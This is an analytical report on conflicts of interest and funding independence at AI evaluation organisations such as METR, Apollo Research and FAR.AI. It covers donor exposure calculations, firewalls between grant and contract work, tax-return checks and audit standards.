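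The news outlet Transformer bars its staff from holding AI stocks. Under its *Editorial standards and ethics*, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company also may not directly cover that company. An evaluation organisation would find the rule on spouses harder to follow than a news outlet does, because it may have only one person with the right expertise. In that case, it can have a second evaluator without the tie check the work, and disclose the tie in the report.

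### The September 2026 dispute over METR

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Bass (2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He claimed that METR depends financially on the growth of more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, which Moskovitz had put into Good Ventures. He said the same money funds the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI and, in his view, spreads alarm that benefits Anthropic. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a Congressional investigation. Three days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the criticism to other organisations that warn about AI.

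The payroll claim is wrong if it means that Anthropic pays METR. METR refuses company money and, according to its conflict of interest policy, which Protos quotes, has never been paid for assessments that identify a company. The policy also says that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". That wording does not limit how much may come from one donor, or from donors who own shares in a developer, so it does not answer the rest of Bass's accusation.

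The dispute mixed payments with marriages, careers and shared beliefs. The table separates them.

| Link | What is on record | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn to METR | $120,000 and a matching pledge of $428,000 in 2025 | Payment from an Anthropic investor |
| Coefficient Giving, under its old name, to METR's predecessor | About $1.5 million in 2022 | Payment before METR became independent |
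| Anthropic to METR | Free tokens and model access | In-kind support |
| Moskovitz or Good Ventures to METR today | METR's list of supporters names neither | No payment on record |
| Coefficient Giving to the Tarbell Center | $3.7 million in two awards | Payment to a different organisation |
| Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | Marriage | Family tie between a funder's co-founder and a developer |
| METR's staff and AI developers | Several former employees | Shared careers, with possible shareholdings |

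The first row comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, which lists Tallinn as the source of an SFF grant. A matching pledge normally pays out only as other people donate, so $548,000 is the most METR would have received. That is about 4% of METR's contributions in 2024 and less than 1% of the $71 million donors promised it in 2026.

Those records neither establish nor rule out the financial dependence that Bass alleges. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is highly critical of the field's funding, reports that METR deliberately diversified away from Coefficient Giving. But METR does not name all its supporters, and those it names include pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which may contain money from people who own Anthropic shares. METR could resolve most of the doubt by publishing what share of its income comes from donors with large stakes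 in developers.

Bass also overstates what is known about the stake when he describes it as worth more than $7.7 billion and as most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The $7.7 billion depends on an estimate that Forbes gave as an upper limit. Even that amount would be under half of the foundation's assets, going by the figures above, though the proportion would be higher if its other investments had shrunk.

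Another weakness in his account of the incentives is that METR's findings cannot count against it. He argues that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, which predicts lenient reports, but also that alarm about AI makes Anthropic more powerful, which predicts frightening ones.

METR's record counts against the simpler suspicion that it avoids criticising Anthropic. METR says that in March 2026 one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Mowshowitz summarises a METR review as questioning Anthropic's methods while agreeing that the risk was low. These examples don't disprove the suspicion, because a captured evaluator could still publish criticism that does little damage.

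The two organisations worked more closely together despite the accusation. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access to its systems. Anthropic can end that arrangement, which gives it more direct influence over METR than any donor's shares do.

### Three ways to measure exposure

Much of the argument about indirect ties comes from people using different percentages for the same organisation. For example, an evaluator with a $10 million budget might receive nothing from developers but $4 million from a donor who holds a quarter of their wealth in one developer's shares.

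- Direct funding is $0 ÷ $10 million = 0%.
- Dependence on the donor is $4 million ÷ $10 million = 40%.
- Wealth-weighted exposure to the developer is 40% × 25% = 10%.

All three figures are correct. The first is how much of the budget the developer could cut off by stopping its payments, which here is none. The second is how much the evaluator would lose if the donor left for any reason. The third is an estimate of the loss if the developer's shares became worthless and the donor reduced all giving in proportion. The donor would then have three quarters of the old fortune and give $3 million, leaving the evaluator with $9 million.

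An evaluator that reports only the 0% figure is accurate but omits the donor. A critic who calls the evaluator "40% funded by the developer" is wrong, because the donor could sell the shares and still give $4 million. The evaluator can lose the full 40% if the donor dislikes a report on the developer, so the 10% figure is not a limit on the donor's influence, though it is easy to misread as one.

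For several donors, the exposures to one developer add up. If gᵢ is the amount from donor i, B the budget and sᵢ the share of that donor's wealth in the developer, the total is

E = Σ (gᵢ ÷ B) × sᵢ

Suppose a second donor gives the same evaluator $1 million and holds 60% of their wealth in the developer. That donor adds 10% × 60% = 6%, and the total rises to 16%. The formula assumes that donors cut their giving in proportion to any fall in their wealth, but many do not, especially those who have already pledged the money.

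Exposure can also change without any new gift. The first donor might have $1 billion, of which $250 million is in the developer's shares. If those shares triple in price and everything else stays the same, the donor has $1.5 billion, half of it in the developer, and the exposure through that donor doubles from 10% to 20%. Anthropic's growth makes this a practical concern, and an evaluator that asked its donors about their holdings in 2024 would need to ask again.

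A donor may also gain from a damaging report on one developer if it holds shares in a rival, so an evaluator should calculate its exposure to each developer separately. Adding a 10% exposure to OpenAI to a 10% exposure to Anthropic would hide that the two could bias its judgement in opposite directions.

Real figures are seldom precise enough for the full calculation, but they can still give an upper limit. Even if all of Tallinn's wealth were in Anthropic, METR's exposure through his 2025 grant would be at most about 4% of a budget the size of its 2024 contributions. Epoch AI's exposure could be much higher, because Coefficient Giving has supplied 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. If all that money came from Good Ventures, and Anthropic shares made up 43% of the foundation's assets, Epoch's wealth-weighted exposure to Anthropic through its donations would be about 41%.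 This estimate is deliberately high, because the 43% assumes the largest possible stake and Coefficient Giving also has other donors.

An evaluator can get better numbers by asking every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget how much of their wealth is in each developer's shares: none, under 5%, 5% to 25%, or more. Donors would not have to reveal their total wealth. The evaluator could then publish all three percentages each year, with the third as a range, and list free tokens separately.

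## Separating grant-funded from contract-funded work

An organisation that takes both grants and contracts can limit how much money comes from each. It can also separate its contract work from its grant-funded research, so that a client who buys a test gains no influence over that research. This firewall can range from two companies with separate boards to an extra column in a budget.

### The six parts of a firewall

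A complete firewall has six parts, each blocking a different way contract income could affect the research. An organisation can adopt some parts without the others.

- Separate legal entities stop money from moving between the two sides without a recorded transaction. They also stop one side's investors or creditors from claiming the other side's assets.
- Separate budgets and timesheets stop grants from paying for a client's work. Without timesheets, a researcher who spends two days a week on a contract can charge the whole week to a grant, and nobody will notice.
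- Separate staff and managers stop someone who has to keep a client happy from also writing or supervising an unpaid assessment of that client.
- Limits on shared information stop researchers from using a client's secrets, and stop the client from hearing early about research that criticises it.
- Independent control of publication stops the people who manage the client from delaying or softening a report.
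- Pay that does not depend on contract income stops individual employees from losing money when a client leaves.

A partial firewall can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a charity sets up a company with separate accounts and staff to handle its contracts, but one director runs both. If a client threatens to leave over a critical report the charity plans to publish, the complaint goes to the director, who also decides whether to publish the report. Separate teams have a similar weakness if everyone's bonus comes from the organisation's total surplus.

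Full separation is difficult for a small organisation. An evaluator may have only two or three people who can test a model for a particular danger, and it needs them for both grant-funded and contract-funded work. Limiting the information shared between the two can also weaken public research, which can benefit from what researchers learn in paid work on unreleased models. An organisation with ten employees could reasonably start with measures that need no extra staff: timesheets, a rule about who approves publication, and salaries that do not rise with contract income.

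### Apollo Research becomes a company

On 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It also argued that safety research and tools fall drastically short of what frontier AI requires, and that frontier AI safety will become a large market, which it intends to help shape.

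A charity can meet growing demand without changing its legal form. It can sell evaluations, as FAR.AI does, and hire more people with the income. But a charity cannot sell shares, and Apollo wanted capital to build a product. Apollo raised a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, from the investment firm 50Y and nine other investors, none of them an AI developer.

Apollo bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had paid for that work, so selling it for less than it was worth would have transferred part of their gifts to the new shareholders. Apollo did not give the price or name the firm in its announcement. It said it had told its philanthropic funders that it might convert, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

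Apollo Research's plans for the money left in the nonprofit were much vaguer. It said the details of the nonprofit's future had "not yet been solidified", but that it aimed to spend the remaining funds on its mission. It gave the examples of building the field of evaluations, the science of scheming (a model's hidden pursuit of its own goals) and governance of the risk that humans lose control of AI. It did not say how much money remained, who would decide how to spend it, or whether the new company could receive any.

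Those details matter because the company works on all three subjects. The nonprofit's funds presumably also include whatever the company paid for the intellectual property. If the company paid $1 million and the nonprofit later granted it $1 million for research on scheming, the company would have got its money back. Such a grant might be lawful and fund good research, but only people with no stake in the company should approve it.

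The new company also needs an internal firewall because it combines philanthropic money with commercial income. Apollo expects philanthropic funders to keep paying for part of its governance work and some of its research, while investors pay for a separate product arm. It has not published how it divides the budgets or whether its staff keep timesheets.

As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote him unless he has a veto, which Apollo did not mention. If the board expands to six, mission directors would have two seats, still a third of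 the votes.

Apollo Research's product work is less separate from its research than the phrase "separate product arm" might suggest. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its monitoring team has a research subteam and a product subteam that "feed into each other". The researchers develop monitors for AI coding agents, the product staff turn them into a tool called Watcher, and experience with customers helps improve both. This is a sensible way to develop a monitor, but it is close to the opposite of a firewall. A different team evaluates developers' models and may be better separated from the product, though Apollo has not described any barrier between them.

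Product sales also create a conflict that Apollo Research's published rules do not clearly cover. Apollo issued those rules in November 2025, two months before the conversion. They bar miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates, but a developer that buys a Watcher licence is making neither. Apollo says its priority customers are companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so the companies it evaluates are also likely buyers. Selling a licence to a developer might give Apollo a reason to evaluate that developer leniently. Alarming findings about coding agents in general would also help Apollo sell monitors.

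### FAR.AI keeps consulting inside the charity

FAR.AI has no separate company for paid work. It relies on its leaders' approval of each engagement, a label on research informed by paid consulting, and its 10% cap. None of these safeguards separates the people who do paid work from those who do independent research.

In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI distinguishes independent, unpaid research from research that "is informed by paid consulting work". The second label suggests that FAR.AI does not intend to separate grant-funded and contract-funded work completely, because the label is needed only if knowledge passes from the contracts to the research. This disclosure is useful, but readers still have to guess whether the client affected the conclusions.

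FAR.AI's strongest safeguard is its right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and it says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may hold back a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, such as exposing a vulnerability before the developer has fixed it, but not to spare a company competitive harm. It also promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models. These promises protect FAR.AI from its clients, but they don't establish who inside FAR.AI decides when a manager who wants to keep a client disagrees with a researcher who wants to publish.

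FAR.AI also says it makes recommendations while its clients keep the authority to carry them out. This stops it from managing a client's safeguards, but not from later assessing a safeguard it recommended. A researcher who advised a developer to install a filter has some incentive to conclude that the filter works, even if the contract ended long ago. FAR.AI could address this by having someone who wasn't involved in the advice do the later assessment.

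### METR's six confidentiality levels

METR has little contract income to separate, since its contract with the European AI Office supplies only a small part of its budget. Its internal barriers are mainly meant to protect information from developers. Its six confidentiality levels, which also cover funding, determine who within the organisation may know what.

METR's strictest confidentiality level applies to unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which developer supplied the model, what it can do and when the evaluation will happen, and only they can run the model or see its output. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its maker as the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows the name. METR also makes a secret copy of its evaluation code for each project. Labels on documents and chat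 channels show the confidentiality level. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR logs slips and near misses.

This is by far the most detailed of the three organisations' published rules on information. METR designed it mainly to prevent leaks, and it is hard to tell how far it also works as a firewall against funders, because METR has not said which level applies to information about donors. Researchers who do not know who is about to give METR a large grant cannot adjust a report to please that donor. But the senior staff who approve reports are best placed to do so, and the rule would not prevent it if they knew about the grant.

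The same secrecy makes outside checks harder. METR tells its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. Staff may not use nonpublic knowledge when commenting on developers, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no other company comes close to one developer's capabilities. These are reasonable conditions for handling developers' secrets, but an outsider who asks staff whether a developer was giving METR access at the time of a particular report may get no answer.

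METR's description of its confidentiality rules dates from February 2026, before six of its employees began working inside Anthropic, and does not explain how they will keep what they learn there separate from METR's work on other developers. Anthropic's competitors have good reason to want that explanation before giving METR similar access.

### What each organisation has published

The table applies the six parts to Apollo's conflict rules and its two 2026 announcements, FAR.AI's transparency page, and METR's pages on its funding, confidentiality and work with developers. It does not cover METR's full conflict of interest policy, which is a separate document.

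| Part of the firewall | Apollo Research | FAR.AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal entities | The company is separate from the old nonprofit, but it both evaluates models and sells products | None; consulting stays inside the charity | None described |
| Separate budgets and timesheets | Not published | Not published, apart from a promise to state developers' share of revenue | Not published |
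| Separate staff and managers | A product arm, and recusal for financial interests; no separate managers described | Not published | Separate project teams for unreleased models, but not for contracts |
| Limits on shared information | As few people as practical see sensitive information | Confidentiality agreements with clients; no internal limits described | Six levels, codenames and restricted access |
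| Independent control of publication | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results; no general right to publish stated | Keeps the right to publish insights that are not confidential | Publishes without developers' approval, subject to redactions |
| Pay that does not depend on contract income | Refuses fees that depend on results; nothing on staff pay | Not published | Not published |

The three organisations may have safeguards they have not published. All three probably keep some internal budgets by project, since funders commonly ask for them. But readers cannot credit an organisation for a rule without knowing what it is.

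The gaps matter more for some organisations. METR has only the European contract to keep apart from its grants, so timesheets would mainly show whether donors were subsidising a regulator. At Apollo, the missing rule on staff pay is more serious. Start-ups with outside investors usually give employees shares or options, and Apollo has not said whether it does. If it does, researchers who evaluate a developer's models would benefit personally when that developer bought Apollo's product. Recusal would not easily solve this, because it would have to exclude every employee with shares.

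METR's control over publication also has limits in practice. It sent companies a draft of its spring 2026 risk report a week before publication to notify them, without asking for their approval, but it admitted that wanting to keep good relationships with them affected some of its judgement calls. Report writers may still censor themselves even when a firewall stops clients from vetoing their work.

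### The claim that a 2022 grant was firewalled

The word "firewall" has also been used for a single grant in the dispute over METR's funding. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, around the time METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, became a team inside it. A METR spokesperson reportedly said this money was firewalled and never used for METR.

The published records neither confirm nor contradict the spokesperson's statement. Open Philanthropy listed two grants to ARC that year, of $265,000 and $1,250,000, which add up to the $1,515,000 at issue. Both were titled "General Support". Such grants are normally unrestricted, so ARC could have spent the money on evaluations unless an unpublished agreement prevented it.

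Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, which covers the larger grant, describes ARC's work as research on how to align AI with human interests and does not mention evaluations. This fits the spokesperson's account, but the description does not restrict how ARC could spend the money. The grant ran for two years from November 2022, so the evaluations team was part of ARC for about the first 13 months, until the separation METR announced in December 2023.

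If there was a firewall, ARC probably set it up itself. A charity's board can set aside unrestricted money for one purpose and later reverse that decision without asking the donor. ARC could support the claim by publishing the board's decision from 2022, together with accounts that show which money paid for the evaluations team's salaries, computing and share of the office. The office share is the hardest to show because general support often pays for rent, bookkeeping and management, and a team inside ARC would normally use all of these.

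ARC's tax returns are a weaker check. A US charity has to list its larger grants to other organisations, so a payment to METR after the separation should appear there. If none appears, that would show that ARC did not pass the money on later, but not what ARC spent while the team was still part of it.

Even if the claim is wrong, the grant has little bearing on METR's independence today. The two grants came to about 11% of the contributions METR received in 2024, and the second was due to end in November 2024, so METR can hardly depend on them in 2026. The claim is more useful as an example of how little the word "firewalled" establishes when nobody publishes the arrangement behind it.

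### What a restricted grant can show

A restricted grant would have been better evidence. The grant agreement states the purpose, the charity must account for the money separately until it spends it, and the funder usually receives a report. The charity generally needs permission to spend the money on something else. A reader who sees the agreement and the accounts can therefore establish what the grant paid for.

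The usual objection is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a charity has $2 million of unrestricted money and plans to spend half on theory and half on evaluations. A donor then gives it $1 million for theory only. The charity can pay for all its theory with the new grant and spend the $1 million it had set aside for theory on evaluations instead. This doubles the evaluations budget, even though all the donor's money went to theory and the accounts are accurate.

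The objection applies only if the charity has unrestricted money to move, and even then the charity can free no more than it already planned to spend on the restricted purpose. If the donor had given $1.5 million for theory, the charity could still have moved only $1 million, and its theory budget would have had to grow by at least $500,000. If other donors had also restricted the charity's original $1 million to theory, the charity could have moved nothing.

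A restriction on a grant is therefore most informative when an organisation has little unrestricted money. Epoch AI received $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and another $600,000 in July for computing. In October the same funder gave it $22.7 million for general support. Epoch can show that the March grant paid for the tracker. But it could now pay for the tracker many times over from general funds, so the restriction is now only weak evidence of which projects depend on that grant.

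The same reasoning applies to ARC. Its accounts might show that none of the $1,515,000 went to the evaluations team. But if the grants paid for theory that ARC would otherwise have funded with other unrestricted money, they still left more of that money available for evaluations.

### Shared costs give researchers a stake in the client

Grant-funded and contract-funded work can also depend on each other through shared overheads, even when neither side spends the other's income. An evaluator with $4 million of grants and $2 million of contracts might spend $1.2 million a year on rent, accounting, security and management. If it splits these costs in proportion to income, the grant side pays $0.8 million and the contract side pays $0.4 million.

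Now suppose that the evaluator loses all its contracts and cannot quickly cut the shared costs, perhaps because it has signed a long lease.

| | With the contracts | Without the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Grant income | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Shared costs paid from grants | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Share of grants spent on shared costs | 20% | 30% |
| Left for research | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |

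The grant side has lost $400,000, an eighth of its research budget, without losing a donor. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, two may lose their jobs. The grant-funded researchers therefore have a stake in keeping the client, even if they have never met anyone who works there. Timesheets and separate budgets would make that stake easier to calculate but would not remove it.

If S is the shared cost, G the grants and C the contracts, the grant side's loss is

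S × C ÷ (G + C)

The loss is the contract side's share of income multiplied by the shared costs, so a cap on contract income also limits the loss. With contracts at 10% of income, as under FAR.AI's cap, the loss in this example would be $120,000, or 3% of the grants.

Researchers have more reason to protect contracts if the profits also pay for research. FAR.AI says any revenue from its consulting supports its charitable mission, which is what donors would want from a charity's commercial work. But if the contracts in the example also produced a $300,000 surplus for research, losing them would cost the researchers $700,000 in total.

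Charging all the shared costs to grants from the start would remove the conflict of interest, because losing the client would then cost the grant side nothing extra. But donors would be subsidising the client by $400,000 in overheads every year.

A better option is for the evaluator to save $400,000 of its contract income as a reserve to cover the contract side's share of overheads for a year after a client leaves. It could also require six months' notice in its contracts, which would bring in another $200,000 towards those costs while it looked for a smaller office. These steps wouldn't permanently remove its financial stake in keeping clients, but they would let it publish an unwelcome report without having to dismiss researchers the following month.

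### What financial auditors may not sell

Financial auditing has a stricter rule for part of this problem. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed by the US Congress in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, bars an accounting firm from selling most consulting services to a listed company while it audits that company's accounts. The prohibited services include bookkeeping, financial computer system design, valuation, internal auditing and management. The firm may sell the company some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. It may sell the prohibited services to companies it does not audit.

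Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Section 201 would have eliminated much of the $27 million and left the audit fee in place. It also stops auditors from judging their own work. For example, a firm that designs a client's accounting system is badly placed to report that the system is faulty. The rule bans the combination of services rather than requiring firms to manage it with an internal firewall. Outsiders can check a ban more easily than a firewall, because they need to know only what the firm sold and to whom.

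Section 201 does not apply to AI evaluators, and developers can choose their own test of independence. Anthropic's test, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm such as Accenture could easily pass the financial part while doing a lot of other business with Anthropic, because no single client matters much to its total income. Andersen was in the same position with Enron, which provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm did. A test of dependence should therefore also cover the team and the managers who do the evaluation.

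A version of section 201 for AI would let Apollo sell Watcher to a bank or a software company, but not to a developer whose models it was evaluating. Apollo would lose some of the customers it most wants, and the developers would lose a supplier that knows their systems well. Because there are so few evaluators and developers, a complete ban could leave some developers with nobody qualified to test their models. A narrower rule might be enough for now. An evaluator could promise not to sell other products or services to a developer while assessing it, or for twelve months afterwards, and to publish any exception along with the price.

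## Checking that the separation holds

An evaluator could break any of these promises without people outside noticing. The more a checker has to take the evaluator's word, the less the check can reveal. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI developers this way, using four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. Checks on evaluators can be ranked the same way. The public can read only what an evaluator has filed or published, while a funder can ask for unpublished records. An auditor inside the organisation can compare those records with one another.

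### A public check on FAR.AI's tax return

FAR.AI is a good candidate for a public check because it caps developer revenue at 10% and posts its tax returns, most recently for 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes charities' filings, has the return's electronic data, and the main totals match those in Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, a copy of ProPublica's page on the charity.

Part VIII of Form 990 divides a charity's revenue by type. Contributions are gifts and grants. Programme service revenue comes from selling services connected with the charity's mission, which for FAR.AI should include consulting.

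| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $7,648,387 | $23,254,628 |
| Programme service revenue | $339,412 | $429,091 |
| Investment and other income | $88,515 | $610,046 |
| Total revenue | $8,076,314 | $24,293,765 |
| Services as a share of revenue | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Total spending | $2,800,898 | $8,602,996 |
| Services compared with spending | 12.1% | 5.0% |

For 2024 the calculation is $429,091 ÷ $24,293,765 = 1.77%. The share fell by more than half from 2023, even though service income rose by 26%, because contributions tripled. Much of the new money was not for immediate use, since FAR.AI's donor-restricted funds grew from $1.4 million to $14.8 million during the year. Comparing service income with spending therefore better shows how much FAR.AI relied on that income.

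FAR.AI promised to publish the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for for-profit developers. If it classified its income correctly, that share is at most 1.77% and could be much lower. FAR.AI put all its service income on one line, labelled "earned revenue", and the return describes several activities that might have produced it: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) on frontier models, running a shared office in Berkeley with 40 to 50 members, and holding workshops. If 45 members had each paid $500 a month for a desk, for example, their fees would account for $270,000, and consulting could have supplied at most 0.65% of revenue.

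The calculation cannot show whether FAR.AI kept to its 10% cap, because the cap also covers developers' gifts, which would appear under contributions. If $3 million of the $23.3 million in contributions had come from a developer, FAR.AI would have exceeded the cap, but the 1.77% figure would be the same.

Annual accounts can also mislead readers about when money arrived. FAR.AI began 2024 with $417,279 of deferred revenue (money received but not yet earned) and ended the year with none. If clients had paid that money in advance, FAR.AI had received nearly all the service income it reported for 2024 by the end of 2023. The money could equally have been grants whose conditions FAR.AI had not yet met.

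The return also appears to contain some mistakes. In the schedule that measures public support, FAR.AI's 2023 entry for gifts and grants is $7,987,799, which is exactly the sum of that year's contributions and service income. The 2024 entry is $200,000 more than the corresponding sum for that year. FAR.AI also reported in one part of the return that an independent accountant had audited its accounts, but answered no to a similar question elsewhere. These mistakes all look clerical, and they don't change the figures in Part VIII. But the 1.77% is accurate only if earned money was correctly separated from donations, and the public support schedule appears to mix the two.

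FAR.AI had not added the promised fraction to *We are committed to transparency* by late August 2026, and the promise has no deadline. The promise should be easy to keep, since the fraction appears to be small, based on the return.

Form 990 also includes yes-or-no questions about how a charity governs itself. FAR.AI reported that it had a written conflict of interest policy and required its leaders to disclose their interests every year, but it answered no when asked whether it regularly and consistently monitored and enforced that policy. That answer may be less damning than it looks, because a charity that answers yes must also explain how it does so. FAR.AI also reported that it had no written policy on keeping and destroying documents, which could hamper a later audit if drafts have been deleted. More reassuringly, it reported that none of the leaders and highly paid staff named in the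 return had pay that depended on its revenue or surplus.

Grants listed on other charities' returns reveal some of FAR.AI's donors. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* counts $31.5 million in such grants from 2022 to 2025. About 81% came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also passed on Coefficient Giving's gifts to MATS. Coefficient Giving may therefore also be the source of FAR.AI's grants, but the totals do not show this. This method also misses gifts made directly by developers, because companies do not file such returns.

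### What a funder can demand

Before it pays a grant, a funder can require an organisation to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from each developer, a list of its clients and a breakdown of staff time between grants and contracts. It can also use the grant agreement to require the same information every year. With one request, a funder could find out whether FAR.AI had kept to its cap, provided it trusted the reply.

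The US government goes further with its own grants. Under current rules, a nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year normally needs an audit that covers its compliance with the grant terms as well as its accounts. The nonprofit must have records of the work people did to back the salaries it charges to those grants. FAR.AI reported that it did not need such an audit for 2024.

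A private funder can pay for a smaller check, which accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The funder and the charity choose specific tests, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. For example, the accountant might trace every payment from an AI developer to a signed contract, or recalculate the developers' share of revenue with free tokens included at list price. This suits an organisation with ten employees because the tests can be few and cheap. But the accountant will carry out only the agreed tests, so a funder that doesn't ask about bonuses won't find out if they depend on contract income.

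A firewall should also keep out funders. A donor with Anthropic shares should not read an unpublished report on Anthropic to check that nobody softened it. The accountant can read the documents instead and give the donor only the results. The public won't learn those results unless the funder or the evaluator publishes them, and a funder has little reason to embarrass an organisation it has just decided to support.

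### What only an auditor with access can test

Checking who read a draft or asked for a change requires internal records, because a tax return cannot show this. Each type of record can reveal a different failure.

| Check | Failure it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a sample of timesheets with calendars, code records and messages | Grants paying for a client's work, or supposedly separate staff working on both sides | Work that left no record |
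| Compare access logs with the list of people allowed to see a file | Client managers or fundraisers opening research they should not see | Conversations |
| Compare drafts from before and after the client's review | Findings that the client weakened or removed | Findings that the writers left out of the first draft |
| Compare the severity of paid and unpaid reports | Leniency towards paying clients | Leniency that affects both kinds of report |
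| Interview current and former staff | Pressure that nobody wrote down | Bias that the staff have not noticed in themselves |

Timesheets are the easiest to test because an auditor can choose how many to check. If 10% of weekly timesheets charge a client's work to a grant, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% do, the chance falls to 45%, and the auditor would need about 150 timesheets to reach 95%. This is feasible, since an organisation with ten employees produces roughly 500 a year. The auditor also has to recognise a wrong timesheet, and so needs to compare the sample with records that people keep for other reasons.

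Access logs are useful only if the organisation has written down who may see what. METR has done this with its confidentiality levels, and it also keeps a record of slips and near misses. An auditor could look for improper access in the logs and then check whether METR's record included it. Software can also enforce some barriers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An auditor could test that claim by examining the system, without relying on anyone's memory. The claim is still Google's own description, and it covers only what the developer learns about the test, not what the evaluator later writes.

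An auditor comparing drafts has to separate legitimate changes from harmful ones. A developer may correct an error or ask the evaluator to remove a security detail. A change from "the safeguard failed" to "the safeguard could be improved" is more worrying if no new evidence explains it. But the two drafts will match if the evaluator wrote the gentler sentence first to keep the developer cooperative, as METR's admission about its spring 2026 report suggests can happen.

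Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator record a plan before testing, including the methods and the evidence needed, and then document and justify every change. They also want reports to distinguish the planned tests from later exploratory ones. An auditor with the plan could notice that a planned test is missing from the report, even if the test never appeared in a draft.

Few evaluators have published enough reports to test for bias by comparing paid and unpaid ones. Suppose 4 of 10 paid reports contain a serious finding, compared with 7 of 10 unpaid ones. Even if payment made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The developers that pay may also differ from those that don't. For instance, an evaluator may choose a model for an unpaid report because it looks dangerous.

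A second team could instead write its own conclusions from the raw results of a sample of paid evaluations, without knowing who the client was. This would resemble the engineering colleges' re-checks in Gujarat. The model and the results stay the same, so any difference between the two teams' conclusions has to come from the writers. This check cannot detect a lenient choice of test, because both teams start from the results the first team collected.

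The auditor should choose whom to interview and include former staff. Staff who speak frankly also need protection. FAR.AI's whistleblower policy forbids retaliation against anyone who takes part in an investigation under that policy. But the policy covers breaches of law and "illegal or dishonest fraudulent activity", and it directs complaints to a supervisor, the chief executive or a board member. An employee whose manager asked them to soften a paragraph about a client might not think the policy applied. An evaluator could extend such a policy to cover pressure on findings and interviews with an outside auditor.

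The auditor also needs permission to read clients' material. FAR.AI says it may involve oversight bodies when warranted, but warns that confidentiality agreements can limit what becomes public. An evaluator can partly prevent this problem by writing into every client contract that an independent auditor may read the contract, drafts and correspondence, under the same duty of confidentiality as the evaluator's staff.

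A financial audit checks whether an evaluator's accounts fairly represent its finances, not whether its firewall works. The auditor could approve the accounts even if a client had rewritten every report. FAR.AI's transparency page links to its tax returns and sets out its policies, but includes no report from anyone who has tested whether it follows them. An evaluator whose firewall had passed such a test would have good reason to publicise the result, so it is sensible to treat any firewall as unaudited until the organisation names the auditor and publishes what the auditor tested.

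### Standards for independence

An auditor needs a standard to compare the evaluator with. One candidate is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. The invitation to the forum's launch, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. Evaluators know better than most people which access and contract terms they need, but they also have an interest in a standard they can meet, which is a reason to check what theirs leaves out. If Bak-Coleman's criticism is right, an auditor who applied AEF-1 could overlook important ties between developers and an evaluator's staff or donors.

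Brundage and colleagues propose a wider standard, in which auditors are free from commercial and political influence. They call for mandatory disclosure, cooling-off periods, and standard terms of engagement so that a developer cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. If every auditor works to the same scope, access and reporting terms, a developer gains less by choosing the most accommodating one. They also want urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

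For enforcement, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the body that has inspected the auditors of US listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The nonprofit could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. The philanthropists, investors and insurers may have money in AI companies, so whoever carried out the assessments would need a conflict-of-interest policy too.

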